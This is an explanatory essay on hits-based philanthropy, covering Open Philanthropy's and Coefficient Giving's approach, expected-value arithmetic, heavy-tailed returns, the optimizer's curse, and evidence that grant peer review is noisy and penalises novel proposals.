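# Hits-based philanthropy and the funding of contrarian research, including AI safety

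## What hits-based funding is and how it differs from ordinary grantmaking

Hits-based giving is philanthropy in which a funder accepts that most of its projects will fail because it expects a few very large successes to produce most of the value. A "hit" is a grant whose benefit is many times its cost and large relative to everything else the funder supports. Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on published evidence. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's work with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, two donors who wanted to give away billions of dollars over their lifetimes. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that GiveWell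 and Open Philanthropy in some ways have "opposite philosophies".

Hits-based funding applies to anything from vaccines to zoning law. Open Philanthropy also made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence a high priority in 2016. Part of the research on those risks concerns AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Definitions vary, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes intended behaviour, goals and values, while noting that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour.

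### Expected value

The case for hits-based giving rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current restatement of Karnofsky's essay, keeps the original's worked example. One grant of $1 million is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. Another, of the same size, has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The second grant's expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first, so a funder who goes by expected value should be indifferent between them. This reasoning does not favour risk for its own sake, since the same funder should choose the safe grant if the uncertain one could prevent only 4,000 deaths.

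Coefficient Giving sets a numerical bar for its grants in global health and wellbeing, as its *Cost-Effectiveness* explains. One unit of value is the benefit of giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life counts as about 100,000 units. A grant should return at least 2,000 units per dollar, or roughly one healthy year for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar clears the bar, and so does a 10% chance of 30,000, because the expected return is about the same.

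The organisation's sample calculation is for a cheap portable scanner that finds lead in paint. The scanner will do much good only if regulatory bodies validate its accuracy, national regulators use it in countries where lead paint is a serious danger, and those regulators then get lead out of the paint market. Staff estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities, and arrive at an expected 0.16% cut in the global burden of lead. That comes to about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, a return of around 6,500 units per dollar.

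The figure is comfortably above the bar, but errors in the probabilities multiply too. If each of the three estimates were 50% too high, the calculation would overstate the return by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the true return would be near 1,900, just under the bar. Coefficient Giving calls such estimates imprecise and uses them as an aid to judgement. Still, estimating the return on a grant that depends on several unlikely steps leaves more room for optimism than estimating the return on a grant for bed nets.

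### Panels, scores and cut-offs

An ordinary research grant starts with a written proposal, which a panel of other researchers reviews. *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the procedure at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. At least three panel members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1, the best, to 9. The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of the applications, and then every member votes privately. Staff average the votes, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases.

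This arithmetic can disadvantage unusual proposals even when reviewers are unbiased. Averaging penalises disagreement. If ten reviewers all give a proposal a 3, it scores 30. If five give another proposal a 1 and five give it a 7, it scores 40 and ranks lower, although half the panel gave it the best possible score. The scale also has a ceiling, so a reviewer who believes that a project might be worth a thousand times more than its rivals can still award nothing better than a 1. Reviewers consider feasibility as well as importance, but they choose the weights themselves, and NIAID notes that a highly significant application can earn an outstanding score even when reviewers are less enthusiastic about its other aspects.

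About half of NIH's institutes used to set a "payline", a cut-off score below which they would usually fund an application (lower scores are better). They sometimes rejected applications inside the payline or funded ones outside it. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from the January 2026 funding round and to weigh the reviews together with their priorities and budgets. In August 2026, NIH proposed withholding final scores and reporting only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the next quarter or not discussed. One reason it gave was that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". These changes give NIH staff more discretion, which brings the agency a little closer to hits-based funding. Meanwhile, review panels have less time for each proposal. Most now discuss 30–35% of proposals because there are so many applications, according to NIH's *Continuation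 of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

GiveWell differs from panel review in another way. It starts with programmes that rigorous academic studies support, such as insecticide-treated nets against malaria, and then looks for charities that run them well. GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* covers the evidence that a programme works, its cost-effectiveness, what the charity would do with more money, and its willingness to let GiveWell publish the analysis. A top charity must offer a high likelihood of significant impact, which GiveWell explicitly contrasts with a lower likelihood of enormous impact. A typical grant was $9 million to Malaria Consortium in March 2024 for preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell (2021), on a page it has since updated, estimates that the money will reach about 1.5 million children and save about 2,500 lives, at $3,600 per life.

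Few research grants could produce a forecast like that. GiveWell concedes that requiring strong evidence and a simple documented case can conflict with doing the most good, and it directs donors who accept this to its All Grants Fund, which can support work outside the top charities. In 2025 that fund took in about $154 million and the Top Charities Fund about $126 million, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*.

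### Karnofsky's 2016 essay

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He gave a few reasons to think that the best opportunities will often be this risky. Some past philanthropists had taken wild risks with enormous results. Foundations have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can tolerate failures that others cannot. He also compared the approach to venture capital, where a few investments supply most of the returns.

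Karnofsky then imagines the biggest success a foundation could have and rejects any rule that would have excluded it. He first rejects requiring strong evidence. Good evidence takes sustained, well-funded effort, so an idea that already has it has probably found other backers, and a newcomer's money adds less. He also rejects deferring to experts, because a hit might be early work that changes expert opinion. But he considers it a bad sign if no experienced person at all agrees with the funder. Where experts disagree, the funder must be willing to pick a side.

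Hits-based funders rely on knowledge of the field in place of evidence and consensus. A funder who knows little about an area will tend either to duplicate what others already support or to pick up projects that others turned down for good reasons. Karnofsky's remedy is to hire people who know the research, the organisations and the other funders thoroughly, or to build trust with someone who does, and then to let the best-informed person decide. Karnofsky argues that a compromise among many people with different views will probably be defensible but is unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. In 2016 Tuna and Karnofsky still signed off on each recommendation, but the long-term aim was for one specialist to determine the strategy and grants in each cause, as Lewis Bollard would for farm animal welfare. The same logic applies to grantees. Karnofsky preferred backing strong leaders with few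 conditions to paying unremarkable ones to carry out the funder's plans.

This removes most of the outside checks on a grant, and Karnofsky was open about the drawbacks. Staff should not expect to justify every decision fully in writing, and some grants will go to projects that the staff's friends recommend and few outsiders like. Karnofsky shared a house with people from the same intellectual community and declined to exclude friends from giving advice or seeking grants. The precautions were to disclose such ties to decision-makers, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues with no connection to the applicant. Karnofsky still expected many outsiders to think the funder overconfident and its evidence thin, and accepted a real risk that they would be right.

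The essay proposes distinguishing boldness from arrogance by whether the funder admits its doubts, works to understand the case against its own view, and meets ordinary standards of honesty. These are sensible tests of conduct, but a funder could pass all of them and still choose badly.

### What the current version changes

Coefficient Giving still does not require consensus or conventional validation, and it defers heavily to the staff closest to a subject. Experienced staff can approve some grants at their own discretion, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. But the tone has changed. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, whereas the organisation now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

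Most importantly, Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, and adds that failed bets can have real downsides. It therefore treats uncertainty as a reason to prefer a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. In the opening example, a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths had the same expected value as preventing 500 for certain. If the true chance is 7%, the gamble prevents only 350 deaths in expectation, so the certain option is better. A grantmaker writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review once avoided grants of middling risk but later concluded that high-impact grants can carry any level of risk.

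Coefficient Giving also expects more from applicants than the 2016 essay described. Grantees should have clear goals and outputs that a funder can recognise, and staff do not fund a project if they cannot say what success would look like. They look for people with strong track records because they think past performance predicts future results even when the idea is untested. They also record the odds of success and track how accurate those forecasts are. Forecasts at least make it possible to check a funder's judgement, which the essay's appeal to deep knowledge did not. The preference for track records is harder to reconcile with the original idea, because an unknown researcher with an unpopular theory may not have one.

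### The examples

One historical example is the Rockefeller Foundation, which in the 1940s began paying scientists to breed better crops for poor countries. This work led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick gave $40,000 for research towards the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely shunned the subject. The March of Dimes, a charity, supported Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine despite scepticism from scientists. Among its own grants, Coefficient Giving cites those for campaigns for more housing and cage-free eggs, and for David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which uses computers to design proteins.

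Baker's grant is the most useful of these because the reasoning from the time survives. Coefficient Giving now presents it as an early bet on bringing unproven machine-learning methods into protein design. According to the original write-up, Open Philanthropy gave $11,367,500 over five years for two purposes. The first was a universal influenza vaccine, which staff thought had an "acceptable probability" of success. The second was to improve Rosetta, Baker's protein-modelling software, where they saw a "high probability" of progress. The write-up mentions deep learning only as something the new data might make possible. Machine learning was still part of the plan. According to a news report quoted by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, about $5.6 million was for basic protein research, including machine-learning techniques for Rosetta.

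Progress on the universal flu vaccine, the grant's long shot, has been slow. Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Universal Influenza Vaccines (Neil King)* records a further grant of $3,230,394 in September 2021, which was still for vaccine candidates. The celebrated results came from the design work. Baker's group built tools that researchers now use widely, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chris Somerville, one of the grant's investigators, had told Haydon in *Open Philanthropy Project awards $11.3M to UW's Institute for Protein Design* that the money would produce useful techniques whether or not the vaccine worked. Part of the achievement also predates the grant, since Baker had been creating entirely new proteins by computer since 2003, according to BioTechniques (2024). The grant seems to have been a good one, but it was well hedged and went to an established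 leader, so it was much safer than a project with a 90% chance of failure.

Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its funding for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might be used against malarial mosquitoes, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding was never authorised. Many of its science projects finish without significantly advancing their field, and others stall. It does not say how many of these failures there have been or how much they cost.

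Without such a count, the successes can illustrate hits-based giving but not test it. The examples were chosen for their success. Open Philanthropy studied a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving foundation initiatives", and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes how the team assembled a summary of its "biggest wins" for the change of name. In a 2016 footnote, Karnofsky acknowledged the problem of survivorship bias but answered that the examples did not come from a huge pool, since each donor would already have been among the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That limits the number of forgotten donors, but it doesn't show how many failed grants each donor made, or whether someone else would soon have paid for the pill or the crops. Karnofsky wrote only that the stories, "if accurate", would imply a major role for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving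 now puts them under the heading "History demonstrates its effectiveness", a stronger claim than a list of successes can support.

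## Working out whether a few successes can pay for many failures

A portfolio of long shots is worthwhile if its hits are large and frequent enough to make up for the failures. Suppose each grant costs the same, has a 5% chance of becoming a hit and otherwise achieves nothing. A hit must then be worth at least 20 times as much as a safe grant of the same size. How often hits that large occur, if at all, depends on how value is distributed across projects.

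### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme cases account for much of the total. Adult heights are not distributed this way, since they cluster around an average and no adult is ten times as tall as another. The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, a power law in which the fraction of projects worth more than v is (m/v)^a. Here m is the smallest possible value, and the exponent a sets how quickly large values become rare. If a = 1.5, about 32 projects in 1,000 are worth more than ten times the minimum, and one in 1,000 is worth more than 100 times. If a = 3, only one in 1,000 is worth more than ten times the minimum, and one in a million is worth more than 100 times.

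The exponent also determines the share of total value that the best projects account for. The top fraction q of projects starts at a threshold t, where (m/t)^a = q, so t = m × q^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution with a above 1, the average value above any threshold is a/(a−1) times that threshold. The top group's average is therefore t/m times the overall average, and its share of the total is q × t/m, which simplifies to q^((a−1)/a). The top 1% of projects account for about 22% of the value at a = 1.5 and about 5% at a = 3.

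When a is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite and the formula fails. The average of a growing sample never settles, because a new record success occasionally pulls it up. A funder in such a field could learn little about the next hundred grants from the average of the last hundred.

Results can also be very skewed without following a power law. A log-normal distribution arises when many random factors multiply, as when a company's value rises or falls by a random percentage each month. It can look like a power law over much of its range, but the probability of extreme results falls faster and the average is always finite. The difference matters most to a funder counting on a hit larger than any in the data.

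### How many grants it takes

If each grant has an independent chance p of becoming a hit, the chance that n grants produce no hits is (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, a funder who makes 20 grants has a 36% chance of getting no hits. With 60 grants, that chance falls to 5%. If p is only 1%, the funder needs about 300 grants to bring it down to 5%.

These figures can easily be wrong. If the funder believes p is 5% but it is actually 2%, there is a 30% chance that all 60 grants fail. Grants that rely on the same theory also tend to succeed or fail together, so 60 grants within one research programme may amount to only a few separate bets.

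Small portfolios usually miss the largest hits. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, drew random portfolios of ten from 1,808 early-stage investments on AngelList, an online investment platform. Before fees, an equal stake in all 1,808 beat 66% of these portfolios, because most of them contained none of the biggest winners. But the average return across random small portfolios is no lower, because a few do extremely well. A funder who cares only about expected value can therefore accept a small portfolio, though it will usually return less than the average.

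### How skewed the results are

Much of the venture capital evidence comes from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in other investors' funds. Its data cover about 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014, according to Startup-Book's *Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016). *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reported that about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (2014) describes another dataset, in which 65% of financings lost money and 4% returned at least ten times the stake. Returns were strongly skewed in both datasets, but neither source fitted a power law to them.

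Othman fitted a power law to the AngelList investments that made money and found an exponent of about 1.3. (Othman gives it as 2.3, using a common convention that adds one.) A log-normal curve fitted the smaller returns well but implied that the platform's best result, a return of over 100 times the investment, was virtually impossible.

Fitted curves can mislead when extended too far. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) proposes a power law for all early-stage returns that is equivalent to a = 1.05. It implies that 67% of investments lose money, close to the figure above. But its theoretical average return is more than seven times the stake, and about two-thirds of that average comes from returns above 1,000 times. Peter Thiel's early investment in Facebook made about 2,200 times its cost, but such returns are too rare for anyone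 to estimate their frequency with confidence. The paper warns that unbounded returns are unrealistic and that most losing investments return nothing.

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) analyses eight datasets on the returns to innovation. They include survey and interview estimates of the value of 772 German inventions whose owners had paid to keep their patents for the full term, royalties from university licences, returns on startups and profits from new drugs. A log-normal curve fitted best in most cases. When the researchers fitted a power law to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample, the exponent was below 1 for everything except drugs. A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, but the full datasets curve away from a pure power law, so this result doesn't show that average returns are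 infinite.

Scherer and colleagues also considered whether the chance of failure alone could explain the skew. An earlier study of 16 companies had estimated the chance of technical success at 57%, of then reaching the market at 65%, and of then earning a good return at 74%, which gives an overall chance of 27%. If 27% of projects succeeded and every success were worth the same, the top 10% of projects would hold 37% of the value, far less than in any of the eight datasets. Successes must therefore differ greatly in value, so a funder cannot create a hits-based portfolio simply by choosing projects that will probably fail.

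Scientific citations are also skewed, but the evidence that they follow a power law is weaker. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, examined 2.2 million articles in 27 fields, counting citations over five years. The tests rejected a power law in 13 fields. In the other 14, a power law usually described fewer than 1% of papers, with exponents between about 2.2 and 3.7 in the notation used here. Other curves generally fitted about as well.

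| What was measured | Sample | Concentration | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture returns (Dixon) | About 7,000 investments | Top 6% produced about 60% of returns | Skewed; no curve fitted |
| Early-stage returns (Othman) | 1,808 investments | Top 1% of profitable investments returned at least 22 times the stake | Power law, profitable investments only |
| Startup returns (Scherer and colleagues) | 1,053 investments, 1969–1988 | Top 10% produced 59–62% of value | Usually log-normal |
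| German patents (Scherer and colleagues) | 772 full-term patents | Top 10% held 88% of value | Usually log-normal |
| New drugs (Scherer and colleagues) | 164 drugs | Top 10% produced 48–55% of value | Usually log-normal |
| Citations (Brzezinski, reporting earlier work) | 3.9 million articles | Top 2% received about 13.5% of citations on average | Power law in the tail of many fields |

Citations measure attention and royalties measure what an owner can charge, so neither is the same as social value. Still, the table suggests that the case for hits-based funding is stronger in some fields than in others.

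### Whether anyone can pick the winners

When a few investments produce most of the returns, choosing well is very valuable, but luck is also easy to mistake for skill. Dixon found that the big winners of "great" funds returned almost 70 times the stake, compared with about 20 times for those of good funds. The great funds also lost money on more of their investments. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay applying venture capital to charity, cites these figures to support accepting many failures. But sorting funds by their returns would put bigger winners at the top even if every manager chose at random.

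Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, tested whether venture capitalists have skill, using data on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. They replaced every investment in each portfolio with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to earn very high returns, and the best investors did no better than the luckiest would have done by chance. The only hint of skill was that real investors had slightly fewer disastrous portfolios.

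This is a serious problem for the idea that expert judgement finds hits, though the test has gaps. Knicker and colleagues did not have company valuations, so they measured success by how much larger a startup's next funding round was than its last. They followed companies only to their third major round, before many of the largest gains appear. They also matched on industry and region, so the test could not measure skill in choosing where to invest, which is a large part of how a foundation chooses a cause. Earlier research found some persistence in fund performance, though with a lot of noise.

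In science, it seems easier to identify productive people than to predict when they will do their best work. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists and found that, after allowing for how much each published at different ages, a physicist's most influential paper could fall anywhere in their career. The paper's model also gives each scientist a factor, Q, which stays constant over a career and raises or lowers the impact of their papers.

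Two papers qualify the finding about timing. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), which studied artists, film directors and scientists, found that a person's best works tend to cluster together. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirmed the random pattern among scientists generally but not among tenure-track faculty. Q is also disputed. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that citation success could be entirely random, partly because scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers' reference lists. If that is right, a record of highly cited papers is weaker evidence of ability than it appears.

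### How far the venture capital analogy goes

Coefficient Giving argues that the hits-based approach may suit philanthropy even better than investing, because philanthropists don't need financial returns. An investor earns only what a company can pay its shareholders, while a philanthropist can count all the value of research, much of which goes to other people. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that even failed experiments often help later research, although the people who ran them struggle to capture that benefit.

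Philanthropy has no equivalent of a share price. When a startup raises another round, new investors risk their own money on an estimate of its value, which gives earlier investors an outside check. A foundation may hear about a project's value only from its own staff and the grantee. The lack of a price does have one advantage, because an investor must pay more for an obviously promising company, but a funder pays only the cost of the work. However, if another donor would have paid for an obviously promising project anyway, the grant has little counterfactual impact, because much the same work would have happened without it.

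A successful investor can also sell the shares to cover losses and make new investments. A successful grant brings the foundation no money, so the foundation has to rely on its endowment or its donors' patience to survive its failures. Feedback on grants is also slower. Knicker and colleagues could record whether a startup raised money again within three years, while basic research may take decades to prove useful, and even then people may not agree on which grants were hits. A grant can also do harm beyond the money spent, whereas a shareholder in a limited company can lose no more than the stake.

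Philanthropy also has a stronger safe alternative than the analogy suggests. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes a 2018 comparison by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, of seven vaccine research programmes with the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. Research on smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines did better than nets, but only by about a factor of two if 60% of people received the vaccine. Full eradication of smallpox raised the factor to as much as 30. Research on the other four vaccines did considerably worse than nets. If a hit is only twice as good as the safe option, half of the grants must be hits to match it.

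### The optimizer's curse

A funder who chooses the grant with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that grant, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Suppose three grants have the same true value and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest estimate will on average be 0.85 too high, because it is the one with the largest upward error. With 30 such grants, the average excess is about 2.

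Differences in the grants' true values reduce the bias, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior expectation, which is what the funder would have guessed before studying that grant. The estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + (error spread/true spread)²), and the prior gets the rest. *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay on charity evaluation, gives an example in which the true effects of different charities have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million and the prior expectation is zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the weight is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a speculative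 charity whose errors have a standard deviation of 200, the weight is 0.2, and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

The essay then simulates a choice among 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones that are equally good on average. A funder who takes the highest estimate picks a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice is usually wrong. Always choosing the well-studied charity with the highest estimate would save nearly twice as many lives. A funder who applies the correction picks a well-studied charity 90% of the time.

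A hits-based funder can object that the true value of speculative grants varies more. This is a good objection, because the correction depends on the ratio between the spread of true effects and the spread of errors in the estimates. If the true effects of the speculative charities had a standard deviation of 400, the weight would return to 0.8. Heavy tails strengthen the objection. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, found very heavy tails in about 1,505 experiments on changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Their *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019) finds that the best response to such tails is to shrink modest estimates severely and leave extreme ones nearly alone, because an extreme result is more likely to be a true outlier than a lucky draw.

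But this reasoning holds only if very large errors are extremely unlikely. They were in Bing's experiments, because a typical one had about 20 million users. A grantmaker's estimate, however, is often a product of several guesses, as with the lead scanner, and can be several times too high. When the errors have heavy tails too, an extreme estimate may well be the result of a very large error. This danger is greatest for speculative grants, because there is so little evidence to check the guesses against.

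A funder can't solve this problem by avoiding numbers. Coverage Critic, in a critique that mentions Open Philanthropy's high-risk grants, observes that informal judgements are vulnerable to it too. The formal correction is hard to apply because nobody knows the true spread of grant outcomes or of the errors in the estimates, and a bad guess about either adds another error. GiveWell makes a related adjustment when it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Coefficient Giving responds to the same problem more roughly, by preferring the less uncertain of two promising grants.

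### Risk and average return

Even perfect data on skew would not show that riskier projects achieve more on average. Skew describes how results differ after the fact, not whether the best results came from projects that looked risky beforehand. In Open Philanthropy's grant to David Baker, for example, the hit came from the safer part of the work.

Investments can have very uneven returns and still earn an ordinary return on average. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 high-technology companies that had sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986, and calculated how a hypothetical $1,000 set aside for each would have grown. By the end of 1995, the stake in Adobe was worth $77,565, while 35 companies had dropped off the stock exchange. The whole portfolio was worth $534,580. The same money in the NASDAQ index, which tracks the exchange where many technology companies list, would have grown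 to $501,908, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In finance, there is reason to expect higher returns from riskier assets, because investors who dislike risk will buy them only at a lower price. Science has no similar market to link risk with reward. Azoulay and Greenblatt write that evidence for a trade-off between risk and reward in science is limited, though they assume one in their own analysis. They cite the Human Genome Project as a counterexample, since it promised enormous benefits and had a very high chance of success when it began.

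Some evidence supports the other side. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* compares incremental and novel products for the Web and mobile phones, and finds that novel ones rarely succeeded but supplied the largest value. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that, among renewed NIH grants, patents cited the results of riskier projects more often. But if reviewers hold risky projects to a higher standard, those that pass should look unusually good even if risky projects in general are no better. The patent finding is a reason to fund more of the risky projects near the cut-off, but not to seek out risk in general.

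The best argument for a funder to take more risk is that it can spread the risk over many more projects than a scientist can. A researcher who tries ten projects in a career, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough, has a 60% chance of never getting one, and may lose the laboratory long before the tenth. A funder supporting 60 such projects has a 95% chance of at least one success. Scientists therefore have good reason to avoid some projects that are worthwhile for society, and a funder that protects them from the consequences of failure may find good projects that others have passed up. This works even if risky projects are no better than safe ones on average, as long as fear of failure has kept some good ones from going ahead.

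Funding many projects only partly spreads the risk when a very small share of them produces most of the return. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, concluded that the total return varies substantially even with a large number of projects. They still recommended supporting many projects and judging a programme by its few big successes, without counting numerous failures against it. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that researchers may be overconfident about their own ideas, in which case some of a funder's caution is justified.

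## What peer review turns down, and how large the penalty is

A funder looking for good projects that others have passed up needs some reason to think that ordinary peer review misses them. Critics of peer review make three complaints, often without separating them: scores are noisy, reviewers mark down novel ideas, and panels avoid risk more than is good for society. The difference matters to a contrarian funder, one that backs work most experts consider unpromising, because noise would scatter good proposals at random among the rejected ones. A bias against novelty or risk would leave more of them among the unorthodox proposals, where the funder could look for them.

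### How reliable the scores are

The complaint that peer review is noisy has the best support. Wang (2026) reviews several measurements of this noise in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Graves and colleagues (2011) used reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian grant applications, 620 of them funded, to simulate the outcomes with different reviewers. About 59% of the funded applications lost in some simulations, and only 9% of all applications won in every one. Mayo and colleagues (2006) found that even the top-ranked proposal in a competition could miss the cut-off, depending on which pair of reviewers read it.

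Discussion among reviewers doesn't reliably make different panels agree more. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) gave the same 65 proposals to two randomly composed panels. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores from before it. Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but moved different panels' scores further apart.

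Noisy peer-review scores can still help predict a grant's results. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship persisted when they controlled for each researcher's record and institution.

Other studies found review scores less predictive. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data for grants that had scored in the top fifth, where most funding decisions now fall, and found that scores predicted productivity poorly. Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. If only one of two grants had produced a highly cited paper, the scores would rank that grant higher 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Wang reports that a review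 of 105 studies by Guthrie and colleagues (2018) concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can usually see results only from funded projects, so they cannot test how well panels separate fundable proposals from hopeless ones. A panel might do that well but be unable to rank the best tenth of proposals, and data on funded grants would then show only its failure to rank them.

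An economic stimulus law in 2009 briefly let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund proposals it would normally have rejected. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the usual cut-off, and found no clear difference in citations per dollar. This suggests that a funder could do reasonably well by supporting proposals that other funders narrowly reject, without any contrarian judgement.

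### Novel proposals

The most direct test of how reviewers treat novelty took place inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with the organisers on a call for research ideas about hormone-related disease. The call drew 150 proposals. The best 12 each won $2,500, and a later round offered $1 million in seed grants. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned each 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals, and scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10, with 10 the best.

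A librarian tagged each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard index of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues measured "intellectual distance" by comparing a proposal's terms with those of the evaluator's own publications. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 terms has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, half of its pairs would count as novel. The researchers converted both measures to percentiles.

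Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with the closest evaluators scoring about one point below the most distant. Evaluators were assigned at random, so distance must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues argue that specialists notice more faults, since the pattern did not fit rivalry or self-interest. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores moved them an average of 32 places out of 150, and there were signs that specialists were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. A contrarian funder who ignores specialists because they are negative may therefore lose useful information.

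The penalty for novelty looked larger. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all scores. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

This result is less secure than the one about distance, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, the author's publications and other features, but they had this information for only 689 evaluations. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those evaluations cover around 50 proposals, and more evaluations of the same proposals don't add new examples of novelty. The researchers also accept that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

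The experiment also shows why noise and bias need different remedies. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in individual scores. Taking that figure at face value, the reliability of an average of three scores is 3 × 0.26 / (1 + 2 × 0.26), or about 0.5, so half of the variation in such averages reflects consistent differences between proposals. With 14 evaluators, reliability rises to about 0.83. Adding reviewers therefore reduces noise, but if most of them undervalue novel work, their average score will still be biased against it.

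Evidence from Europe points the same way. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, began in 2007 with a mission to support "high-risk/high-gain" work. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) examined about 8,700 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013. They did not have the proposals, so they measured novelty using each applicant's papers from the previous five years. They counted an applicant as highly novel if at least one paper was in the top 1% of its field for citing combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 14% of applicants qualified.

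Novel applicants and others had similar raw success rates. A penalty appeared once the researchers controlled for other differences, above all whether the applicant had a very highly cited paper. Novel applicants were more likely to have one, and ERC panels strongly favoured people who did. If an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a very highly cited paper had a 10% chance of a grant, about the average, the estimates imply that a similar applicant would have a chance of about 7% with only a highly novel paper, 20% with only a very highly cited one, and 15% with both. The penalty shrank when the researchers used a less extreme definition of novelty.

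Veugelers and colleagues say the penalty is larger for early-career applicants, but the 2022 paper's main estimates for junior and senior applicants differ by less than their margin of error. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that the penalty is larger for applicants outside top institutions. Its title replaces "risky" with "novel", which describes the measure better.

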